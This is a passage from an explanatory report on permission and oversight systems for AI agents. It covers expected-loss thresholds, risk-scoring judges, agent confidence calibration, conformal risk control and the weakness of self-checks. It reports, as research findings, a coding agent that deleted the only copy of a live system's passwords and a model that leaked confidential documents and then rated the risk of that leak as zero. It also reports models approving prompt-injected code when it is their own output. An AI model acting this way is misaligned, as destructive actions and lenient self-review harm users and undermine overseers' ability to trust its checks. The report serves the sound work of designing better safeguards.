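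The rule treats *p* as a real probability, and separate evidence is needed to show whether an agent's own confidence can serve as one. Errors in *L* matter just as much, because the decision to allow depends on the product *pL*. Overestimating the loss tenfold has the same effect as overestimating the probability tenfold. The value of *L* for a lost backup or a colleague's deleted branch will usually be a rough guess.

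An organisation with no usable estimate of *p* can still set limits by *L*. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends setting an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. His five levels range from a person doing all the work to an agent acting alone, with audits afterwards. The scheme ignores how clear the user's instructions are, so it treats a precise request to delete one named message the same as a vague one, but it is still much better than one threshold for everything.

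### Responses between yes and no

Instead of refusing the branch deletion, the system could reduce *L*. It could give the agent read-only access, letting it list the branches but not remove them, so a misreading of the request would do little harm. It could also narrow the scope, for example by permitting the deletion of one branch that the user named rather than all eleven.

A shorter-lived token gives a misbehaving agent less time to do damage. Zeltser applies the same idea to an organisation's decisions by giving each grant of autonomy an expiry date, after which someone must review it. Cheng and colleagues suggest further precautions for documents, such as limiting how fast a user receives information and restricting later access based on what that user has already seen.

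A second check doesn't reduce the possible loss, but it can improve the estimate of *p* if it goes to someone who has the missing evidence. A security officer may understand the danger of a deletion better than the user but still not know whether the user was thinking of the server.

Sometimes a less drastic action is better than asking. Suppose the agent can move the branches to an archive, which reduces the loss from a mistake from 1,000 to 20. If the user did want them deleted, the leftover clutter is a loss of 2. At *p* = 1%, the expected loss from archiving is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.2. A flawless check would still be better if it added a loss of only 1. But if checking means interrupting someone, at a loss of 5, the agent should archive the branches without asking.

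### A model that scores risk and uncertainty

Fleming and colleagues combine several of these responses in their proposal for agents whose tasks appear in no database. An agent submits its goal to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge also receives a list of the available tools, each with a risk score, and some fixed principles such as "Always prefer read-only access". It then produces three things:

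- a policy, which lists the tools the agent may use and what it may do with each;
- a composite risk score, which in the simplest version is the highest score of any tool in the policy;
- an estimate, from 0 to 1, of its uncertainty about the policy it has written.

If either the risk score or the uncertainty estimate is above its threshold, the request goes to a human security officer. Otherwise the system approves it and issues a token. Both of the paper's worked cases use a risk threshold of 8.0 out of 10 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.6.

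In the first case, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic for analysis and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup 7.0, so the composite score is 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75 because the situation is new and complex. An analyst reviews and approves the plan, and the agent gets a token that lasts about ten minutes, with heavy auditing. In the second case, an agent wants to read the day's new sales leads and post the total to a company chat channel. The risk score is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the request without human review.

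The paper reports no experiment. Fleming and colleagues chose the scores to illustrate the design, and the cases can't show whether the rule is good. Both scores exceed their thresholds in the first case and neither does in the second, so almost any way of combining the scores would give the same answers.

The rule looks weaker when the two scores disagree. A rough test is to treat the risk score as *L* and the uncertainty as *p*, although the fit is imperfect because the judge's uncertainty about its policy may have sources other than the user's wishes. A routine firewall change with a risk of 9.5 and an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected loss of about 0.1, yet the system sends it to a person. A request with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 has an expected loss of about 4.7, nearly 50 times as much, and the system approves it automatically. The derived rule would instead compare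 each expected loss with the burden of asking a person.

How bad this is depends on what the risk scores mean. Cheng and colleagues note that sensitivity levels usually correspond to orders of magnitude of loss. If each point of risk also meant ten times as much damage, the two requests would have similar expected losses, and it would still be odd to approve one automatically and send the other to a person.

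A good argument for the risk threshold, though, is that a judge that reports an uncertainty of 0.01 may be wrong. Suppose the designers don't trust any estimate of *p* below 1%, and treat lower estimates as 1%. With *c* = 1, the derived rule then requires a check for every action with *L* above 100, however confident the judge is. This risk threshold prevents a confident mistake from releasing the most dangerous actions.

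The uncertainty threshold is harder to justify for harmless requests. If the worst possible loss matters less than the inconvenience of asking, asking is never worthwhile, however high the judge's uncertainty. But the judge calculates the risk score from the tools listed in a policy it wrote. If its uncertainty about that policy is very high, the policy may list the wrong tools, which makes the low risk score unreliable too.

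Together, these arguments support keeping both thresholds and adding a limit on expected loss. A request with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 would then go to a person. The designers would also need to decide when to refuse a request outright, since the published rule only covers approval and escalation.

### What happens when the thresholds move

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares thresholds on actual classifiers for a related problem, deciding before a task starts which permissions the agent will need. It uses 600 invented office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it requires out of a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A classifier reads the task description and estimates the probability that each permission is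 needed. The system grants a permission if its probability passes a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions.

Noyan tested two main classifiers on 100 of the tasks. One was RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model that he trained on the remaining 500. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, which he gave only six examples. He ran both with thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions. RoBERTa withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, against 11% for Haiku. It granted at least one unneeded permission in 23% of tasks, against 42% for Haiku.

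The table shows the results for all the thresholds tested, from strictest to loosest. "Excess" is the average weight of unneeded permissions granted per task, where a high-risk permission counts 3, a medium-risk one 2 and a low-risk one 1.

| Thresholds (high / medium / low risk) | RoBERTa: tasks that lost a needed permission | RoBERTa: excess | Haiku: tasks that lost a needed permission | Haiku: excess |
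|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 27% | 0.42 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 14% | 0.91 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.63 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 22% | 0.65 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.72 | 11% | 1.26 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 10% | 2.88 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The share of tasks that lost a needed permission had to be below 10%, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the permissions. No setting met both. Haiku's loosest setting came closest to the first condition, with exactly 10% of tasks losing a needed permission, but its precision was only 0.70.

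Adjusting the threshold to the risk helped less than the derivation might suggest. Thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gave Haiku the same results as a flat 0.5 and barely changed RoBERTa's, probably because the classifiers gave most permissions a probability near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 affected few decisions. RoBERTa did somewhat better with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which cut its excess from 0.65 to 0.53 without causing more tasks to fail. With only 100 test tasks, differences of a few tasks mean little.

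Noyan recommends those last thresholds, which imply a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Under the two-option rule, requiring a probability of 0.8 for high-risk permissions makes sense if granting an unneeded permission is four times as bad as withholding a needed one. For low-risk permissions, a threshold of 0.4 implies that the unneeded grant is only two-thirds as bad. An unneeded permission does no harm unless the agent later misuses it, so its expected harm is far below that of an unauthorised deletion, and a ratio of four may be high enough even for a high-risk permission.

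Which classifier is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, Haiku spares ten tasks in every hundred from losing a needed permission, but adds 49 units of excess. It's the better choice if losing a needed permission is worse than about five units of excess, the equivalent of between one and two needless high-risk permissions. That seems likely if the task then fails, and less likely if the agent can ask for the missing permission and get it in a few seconds.

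The results provide little evidence about security under attack, because every task was legitimate and the company was invented. But they suggest that a designer can gain more by changing which decisions the classifier makes than by adjusting its thresholds. When Noyan simulated a fixed allowlist for sending email outside the company and left the other permissions to RoBERTa, average precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%. Raising every threshold to 0.8 achieved about the same precision, but 27% of tasks lost a needed permission.

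Permission to read a database caused about a third of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't fix this, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. He proposes splitting the permission by sensitivity, so that an agent could read the harmless records without the sensitive ones.

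## Can the agent's own confidence set the threshold?

The rules for allowing, blocking or checking an action all use *p*, the probability that the action is unauthorised. The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the agent that proposed the action. If it is 90% confident that the user meant the branches on the server, then *p* is 10%.

The agent's confidence can set the threshold only if it matches what actually happens. Most research has tested whether agents can predict if they will complete a task, which is a slightly different question from whether the user authorised an action. The coding agent that deleted the only copy of a live system's passwords still passed its benchmark's completion test. A forecast of certain success would therefore have been correct, but it would not have been evidence that the user had authorised the deletion.

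### Where a confidence figure comes from

A designer can ask the model how likely its output is to be correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answers and asked for the probability that a given answer was true. They found that larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions, but this may not carry over to an agent's task, which can take dozens of steps. Any model can state a probability, and doing so takes only a few extra words of output. The main weakness is that the stated probability may have little to do with the outcome.

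Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), so a developer can see how probable the chosen tokens were. This takes almost no extra effort if the provider reveals the probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) collects them from every step of a run, because the last action alone may not show earlier problems. But a model can give high probabilities to the tokens of a delete command that it shouldn't run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that token probabilities predicted a small model's success better than its stated confidence did. After further training, however, the model's token probabilities were highest on steps from runs that failed.

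A system can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten plans for "clean up old branches" delete only local branches, the confidence in that reading is 80%. Fleming and colleagues suggest either using this method for their judge or polling several different models. Ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one. Repeated sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If an agent always takes "old branches" to include those on the server, the measured confidence in that wrong reading will be 100%.

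Finally, a developer can train a probe, a small model that predicts success from the activity inside the agent's network. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built probes for three fairly small open models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. The probes predicted success better than the output-based methods tested, and needed no repeated sampling. But a probe requires labelled runs for training and access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model usually doesn't have.

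### Good calibration on average

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its actions are authorised, so that 90% of the actions it gives 90% confidence turn out to be authorised. The table shows invented results for 10,000 proposed actions, 150 of which are irreversible.

| Stated confidence that the action is authorised | All actions: authorised | Reversible: authorised | Irreversible: authorised |
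|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 7,920 of 8,000 (99%) | 7,860 of 7,900 (99.5%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 90% | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) | 1,332 of 1,470 (90.6%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 60% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 291 of 480 (60.6%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases at each confidence level. Here the error is 0 for all actions together, but it is 0.34 for the irreversible actions, which matter most, because the agent is overconfident about them.

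If a wrong deletion causes a loss of 1,000, a permission system designer who trusts the 99% figure expects to lose an average of 10 for each deletion allowed, but the actual average is 400. Recalibrating the scores on all the data wouldn't help, because overall confidence already matches overall accuracy and irreversible actions are only 1.5% of the total.

Calibration also depends on whether the confidence is about a single step or the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that calibration on whether each step is right does not carry over to whether the run reaches its goal. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one bad step can ruin a run, however confident the agent was about the others.

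### Can agents predict their own success?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code alone or after seeing the finished work. The second copy could read files but not run the tests.

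The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, before → after the work | AUROC, before → after the work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% → 73% | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% → 77% | 0.53 → 0.51 |
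| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.55 |

Each model's predicted success rate was at least twice its actual rate. Across the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

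Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates into observed success rates, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so they are no better at separating good work from bad. Estimates can be calibrated without separating the two at all, as when every task is given a 35% chance and 35% of tasks succeed.

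Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested what models do with their confidence estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that the model could do about half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money, although it got no better at recognising which tasks it could do.

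All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. A permission system that applies the right threshold to a bad estimate of *p* has the same problem.

Evidence is mixed on whether an agent's confidence becomes more useful as its work progresses. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, while most of the OpenAI models got modestly better at telling success from failure.

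Kaddour and colleagues instead had a separate copy of the model judge partial runs. Its confidence fell in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three-quarters of the way through, the average estimated chance of success was 17%, below the true success rate, and AUROC was 0.52. A system that called for help whenever this model's confidence dropped would interrupt successful and failed runs almost equally.

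Both studies used models that are now outdated. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling which tasks they could do, though the Claude models did improve, so upgrading may not fix the problem.

Training can help. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to report at each step the chance that the whole run would succeed. The main reward for a stated confidence *c* was

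reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 30% earns 0.79 on average and reporting 90% earns 0.43. Reporting the true chance always earns the most.

On recorded runs from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In two of the environments, however, a formula using only the number of steps and the output length outperformed the trained model. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the model's AUROC was 0.63–0.81, so it had learned more than how far the run had progressed.

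In live runs of one environment, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This is a serious limitation for access control, where the user has already chosen the task and the system has to judge individual actions within it.

### Acting only when confident

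An agent with imperfect confidence can still act on its surest decisions and abstain from the rest, which in a permission system means passing them to another check. Coverage is the share of actions on which it doesn't abstain. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and should also reduce the error rate among the actions that go ahead. With the invented figures from the calibration table, the trade looks like this:

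| Act if confidence is at least | All actions: coverage | All actions: error rate | Irreversible: coverage | Irreversible: error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 42% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.4% | 87% | 40% |
| 99% | 80% | 1.0% | 67% | 40% |

The agent cuts its overall error rate by about three-quarters when it abstains on a fifth of all actions, but its error rate on irreversible actions hardly changes.

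This agent states only three levels of confidence, so there are only three thresholds to choose from. Real models can have a similar problem. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), one model's stated confidence was so coarse that adjusting the threshold made its accuracy jump, while confidence from a probe allowed finer control.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

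A score doesn't have to be a true probability to be useful. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, uses labelled cases to find a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. Let

- *n* be the number of labelled cases;
- λ be the threshold, where a higher λ is stricter;
- *R*(λ) be the average loss on the labelled cases at that threshold;
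- *B* be the largest possible loss on one case;
- α be the highest acceptable average loss.

The method picks the smallest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

To control the miss rate, a designer collects *n* actions that the system should block and counts a loss of 1 for each one it allows. The condition then becomes

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 999 such actions and a limit of 1%, the designer can use the lowest threshold that lets through no more than nine of them. With a limit of 0.1%, the threshold can't let any through. With fewer than 999 actions, no threshold meets the 0.1% limit on this test, so the system has to block everything.

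The extra 1 in "misses + 1" counts the next, unseen case as a miss. With that case included, the formula keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases to at most α. If the next case is equally likely to be any one of them, its expected loss is therefore also at most α. This guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled cases the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

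The guarantee also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. Misses meet this condition because raising λ can only block more actions, but the error rate among allowed actions can rise because a stricter threshold also reduces the number allowed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) handles errors among accepted outputs by testing thresholds from the strictest downwards and stopping at the first that fails.

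A limit on the average can hide the worst errors here too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the body of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes, like a recipient or a bank account, made up about 12% of all fields. If all the violations fell in those fields, an average limit of 1% would allow a violation rate of about 8% among them (1%/0.12). The paper therefore gives each kind of field its own threshold.

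### When future cases are different

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A new model may break this assumption by proposing different actions or expressing confidence differently, and a new task may break it by involving resources missing from the labelled set. An attacker has a reason to look for cases unlike any in that set.

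For a threshold fixed in advance, Rahman and colleagues give a limit of α + *d* on the expected loss, where *d* is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With α at 1% and *d* at 5%, the limit is 6%. But nobody can measure *d* for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

In replays of recorded runs from six models, the separate thresholds kept violations in the destination fields below a 2% limit under all eight unfamiliar combinations of attack and model. But estimated task success fell from 35.1% without a defence to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones.

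The system did worse on new attacks that made the detector nearly useless. A single threshold carried over from the earlier attacks let violations through in 4.8% of destination fields on average and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating separate thresholds on the new attacks brought violations below the limit, but the system then blocked or altered 84% of legitimate fields. A conformal guarantee can hold even with a poor score, because the threshold can be strict enough to block nearly everything.

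Calibrated probabilities can also fail when only the success rate changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem for predictors moved from one agent to another. Suppose a score means an 80% chance of success in a setting where half of all runs succeed. The score multiplies the odds of success by four. If only one run in five succeeds, the odds start at 1 to 4, so the same score means a 50% chance. A miss rate measured only on dangerous actions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common those actions are.

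### How many labelled cases are enough?

A designer who wants to be confident about one particular threshold, rather than about the average over many possible calibration sets, can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose a system misses *k* of *n* independent dangerous cases. The upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate *m* at which *k* or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. If there were no misses, that means

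(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula for other confidence levels, and a formula of this kind gives about 4,600 cases at 99% confidence.

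The requirement grows if the system does miss something:

| Misses found | Dangerous cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Dangerous cases needed to support a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,290 |

Finding 3,000 dangerous cases may mean labelling many harmless ones. It takes about 75,000 labelled actions if 40 in every 1,000 proposed actions should be blocked, and 750,000 if only 4 in 1,000 should. Rahman and colleagues ran into a smaller version of this problem with fields that contain passwords or other credentials. They had about 91 examples across all six models, while a 1% limit at 95% confidence needs about 300. They had to group credentials with other high-risk fields, so their guarantee covers the group but not credentials on their own.

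A team could invent the missing cases, but the result would apply only to actions like the invented ones. Thousands of variations on one branch deletion also don't count as thousands of independent cases. The labels have to be right too. If reviewers mistake a dangerous action for a legitimate one, it drops out of the test, and the system isn't penalised for allowing it. Since people disagree somewhat about what a user authorised, a measured miss rate of 0.1% could easily be smaller than the error in the labels.

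The same arithmetic limits how far a designer can trust an agent that reports very high confidence. Suppose an agent reported at least 99.9% confidence about 300 past irreversible deletions, and all of them turned out to be authorised. That record supports a *p* below 1% for similar deletions, but not below 0.1%. In the earlier example of an irreversible deletion, the system should skip a further check only if *p* is below 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,000 such deletions without a mistake. Until an organisation has that record, the system should require a further check before an agent deletes the eleven branches, however confident the agent is.

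## Why is checking one's own work a weak basis for permission?

The easiest further check is to ask the agent, before it deletes the eleven branches, to reread the request and decide whether the user really meant the server. This is a self-check, because the model that proposed the action also assesses it. The system could instead show the request and the command to another model, or gather outside evidence by running the software's tests or querying the server to see who has worked on each branch.

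When an agent checks its own work, it usually rereads the same text it may have misread the first time, but a query can return a fact the agent never had, such as a colleague's recent changes.

### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends mostly on how many wrong outputs also pass. Suppose an output is 90% likely to be right, and a check passes 95% of right outputs and a share *m* of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output is right once it has passed is

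(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × *m*)

The table compares a lax check with a stricter one.

| Wrong outputs that pass (*m*) | Probability right after a pass | Probability right after a fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 92.4% | 60% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 36% |

A pass from the lax check raises the chance that the work is right by only 2.4 percentage points. The same figures apply if "right" means "authorised". In the earlier example, a reversible edit should run without further checks if the chance that it is unauthorised is below 5%. A pass from the lax check leaves a 7.6% chance, which is too high, while a pass from the stricter check leaves 2.3%, which is low enough. The irreversible deletion needed a chance below 0.1%, which a single check could achieve only if it passed fewer than 1 in 100 unauthorised actions.

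Running the lax check twice doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes both times. Every output that passed once passes again, so the probability stays at 92.4%. If the two runs made independent mistakes, passing both would raise the probability to 94.3%.

Real checks are probably partly correlated. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically. In its example, half of the answers are right, and each check passes all of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes five independent checks is 99.8% likely to be right. If the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, that falls to 95.3%, which makes the answer about 20 times more likely to be wrong. The later checks add little because the wrong answers that pass the early ones are mostly those that this kind of check tends to miss. If some errors pass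 every time, repeating the check can't raise reliability above a certain limit. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in real systems.

### Do models find their own mistakes?

In 2023, language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

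Some earlier papers that reported gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. A permission system can't use this method because it would need the correct answer in advance.

A second look can also do more harm to a good model than to a poor one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the change in accuracy:

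change = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it fixed 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. But 89% of its answers were right to begin with, so it made 159 right answers wrong and fixed 122 wrong ones. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, its accuracy would have risen by nearly 15 percentage points.

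Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Newer models do better, especially on problems where they can verify the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles and several other benchmarks. In the puzzles, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The table compares results on the puzzles with results on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

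| Model | Logic puzzles, before → after self-correction | Multiple choice, before → after self-correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change any of its correct puzzle solutions to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it changed about 13% of all its answers from wrong to right and about 13% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to verify the answers to various reasoning tasks. Self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers were rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). It tended to have little effect or make answers worse on tasks that the raters considered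 neither verifiable nor demanding in reasoning, such as recommending a film.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have overcome the tendency to correct their own errors less reliably than a user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. The 14 open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. In reasoning models, the gap was small and sometimes reversed.

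The models without reasoning training often had the knowledge they needed to correct the errors, since the gap shrank by 89.3% when Tsui added "Wait" after the error. But he had planted these errors, so 64.5% is not the rate at which models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the mistakes a model leaves uncorrected may therefore be ones it can't recognize even when they are presented as someone else's.

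### Leniency towards one's own actions

A permission check usually involves judging a finished action, and models tend to judge an action less strictly when they have just taken it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. A model rated the same action both in the conversation where it had produced it and in a new conversation, where the action was part of a message from the user.

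In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its working code from its faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated the code in its next reply and to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same reply. Its ratings also rose, and most of the increase went to faulty code. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that complied with a prompt injection if the code was its own output from earlier in the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them.

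Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the action's position in the conversation rather than from knowing who wrote it. Giving one model a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help. This is compatible with Tsui's results for reasoning models, because those models corrected errors while still working on an answer.

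Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action to a new conversation before asking the model to judge it, which is easy to do. They also warn that developers who test a self-check only on other models' mistakes could miss the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its AUROC was 0.99 wherever the code appeared. The experiments used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

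The evidence is more mixed on whether models favour their own work when they grade many models' outputs. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own runs by about twice the gap between the top two models, while Grok 4.5 showed almost no favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the measured bias came from judges being unsure about hard cases. Controlling for this cut the bias by 68% to 99% on most benchmarks, but a clear bias remained on one.

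Models seem to favour their own work less when the grading criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on health questions, but bias was comparatively low on more verifiable criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of favouritism between two models that graded answers against a fixed rubric. Whether the user intended an action is a much vaguer criterion than any of these.

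### Does a different model help?

A model from another company would not be reviewing its own reply, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

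*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found strong overlap in errors among much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two such judges are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so when the first judge is wrong, the second agrees with it about 62% of the time. The second judge is therefore not much better at catching the first judge's mistakes than the lax check that passed 70% of wrong outputs. Agreement between the judges raises the probability of a right answer from 92% to about 95%, but would raise it above 99% if their errors were independent.

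Other evidence suggests less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. It isn't clear how much using a model from a different supplier helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to judge labels for online products, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between models of one family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between error correlations within and across families. An organisation would have to measure the overlap on its own agents' actions.

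The most direct comparison of self-review and outside review is in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

This supports using a different reviewer, but the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Some of Song's records are also of doubtful quality, and he excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that a model had produced its findings. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so a pass from both reviewers would be weak evidence that a document had no errors.

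### When checking is easier than producing

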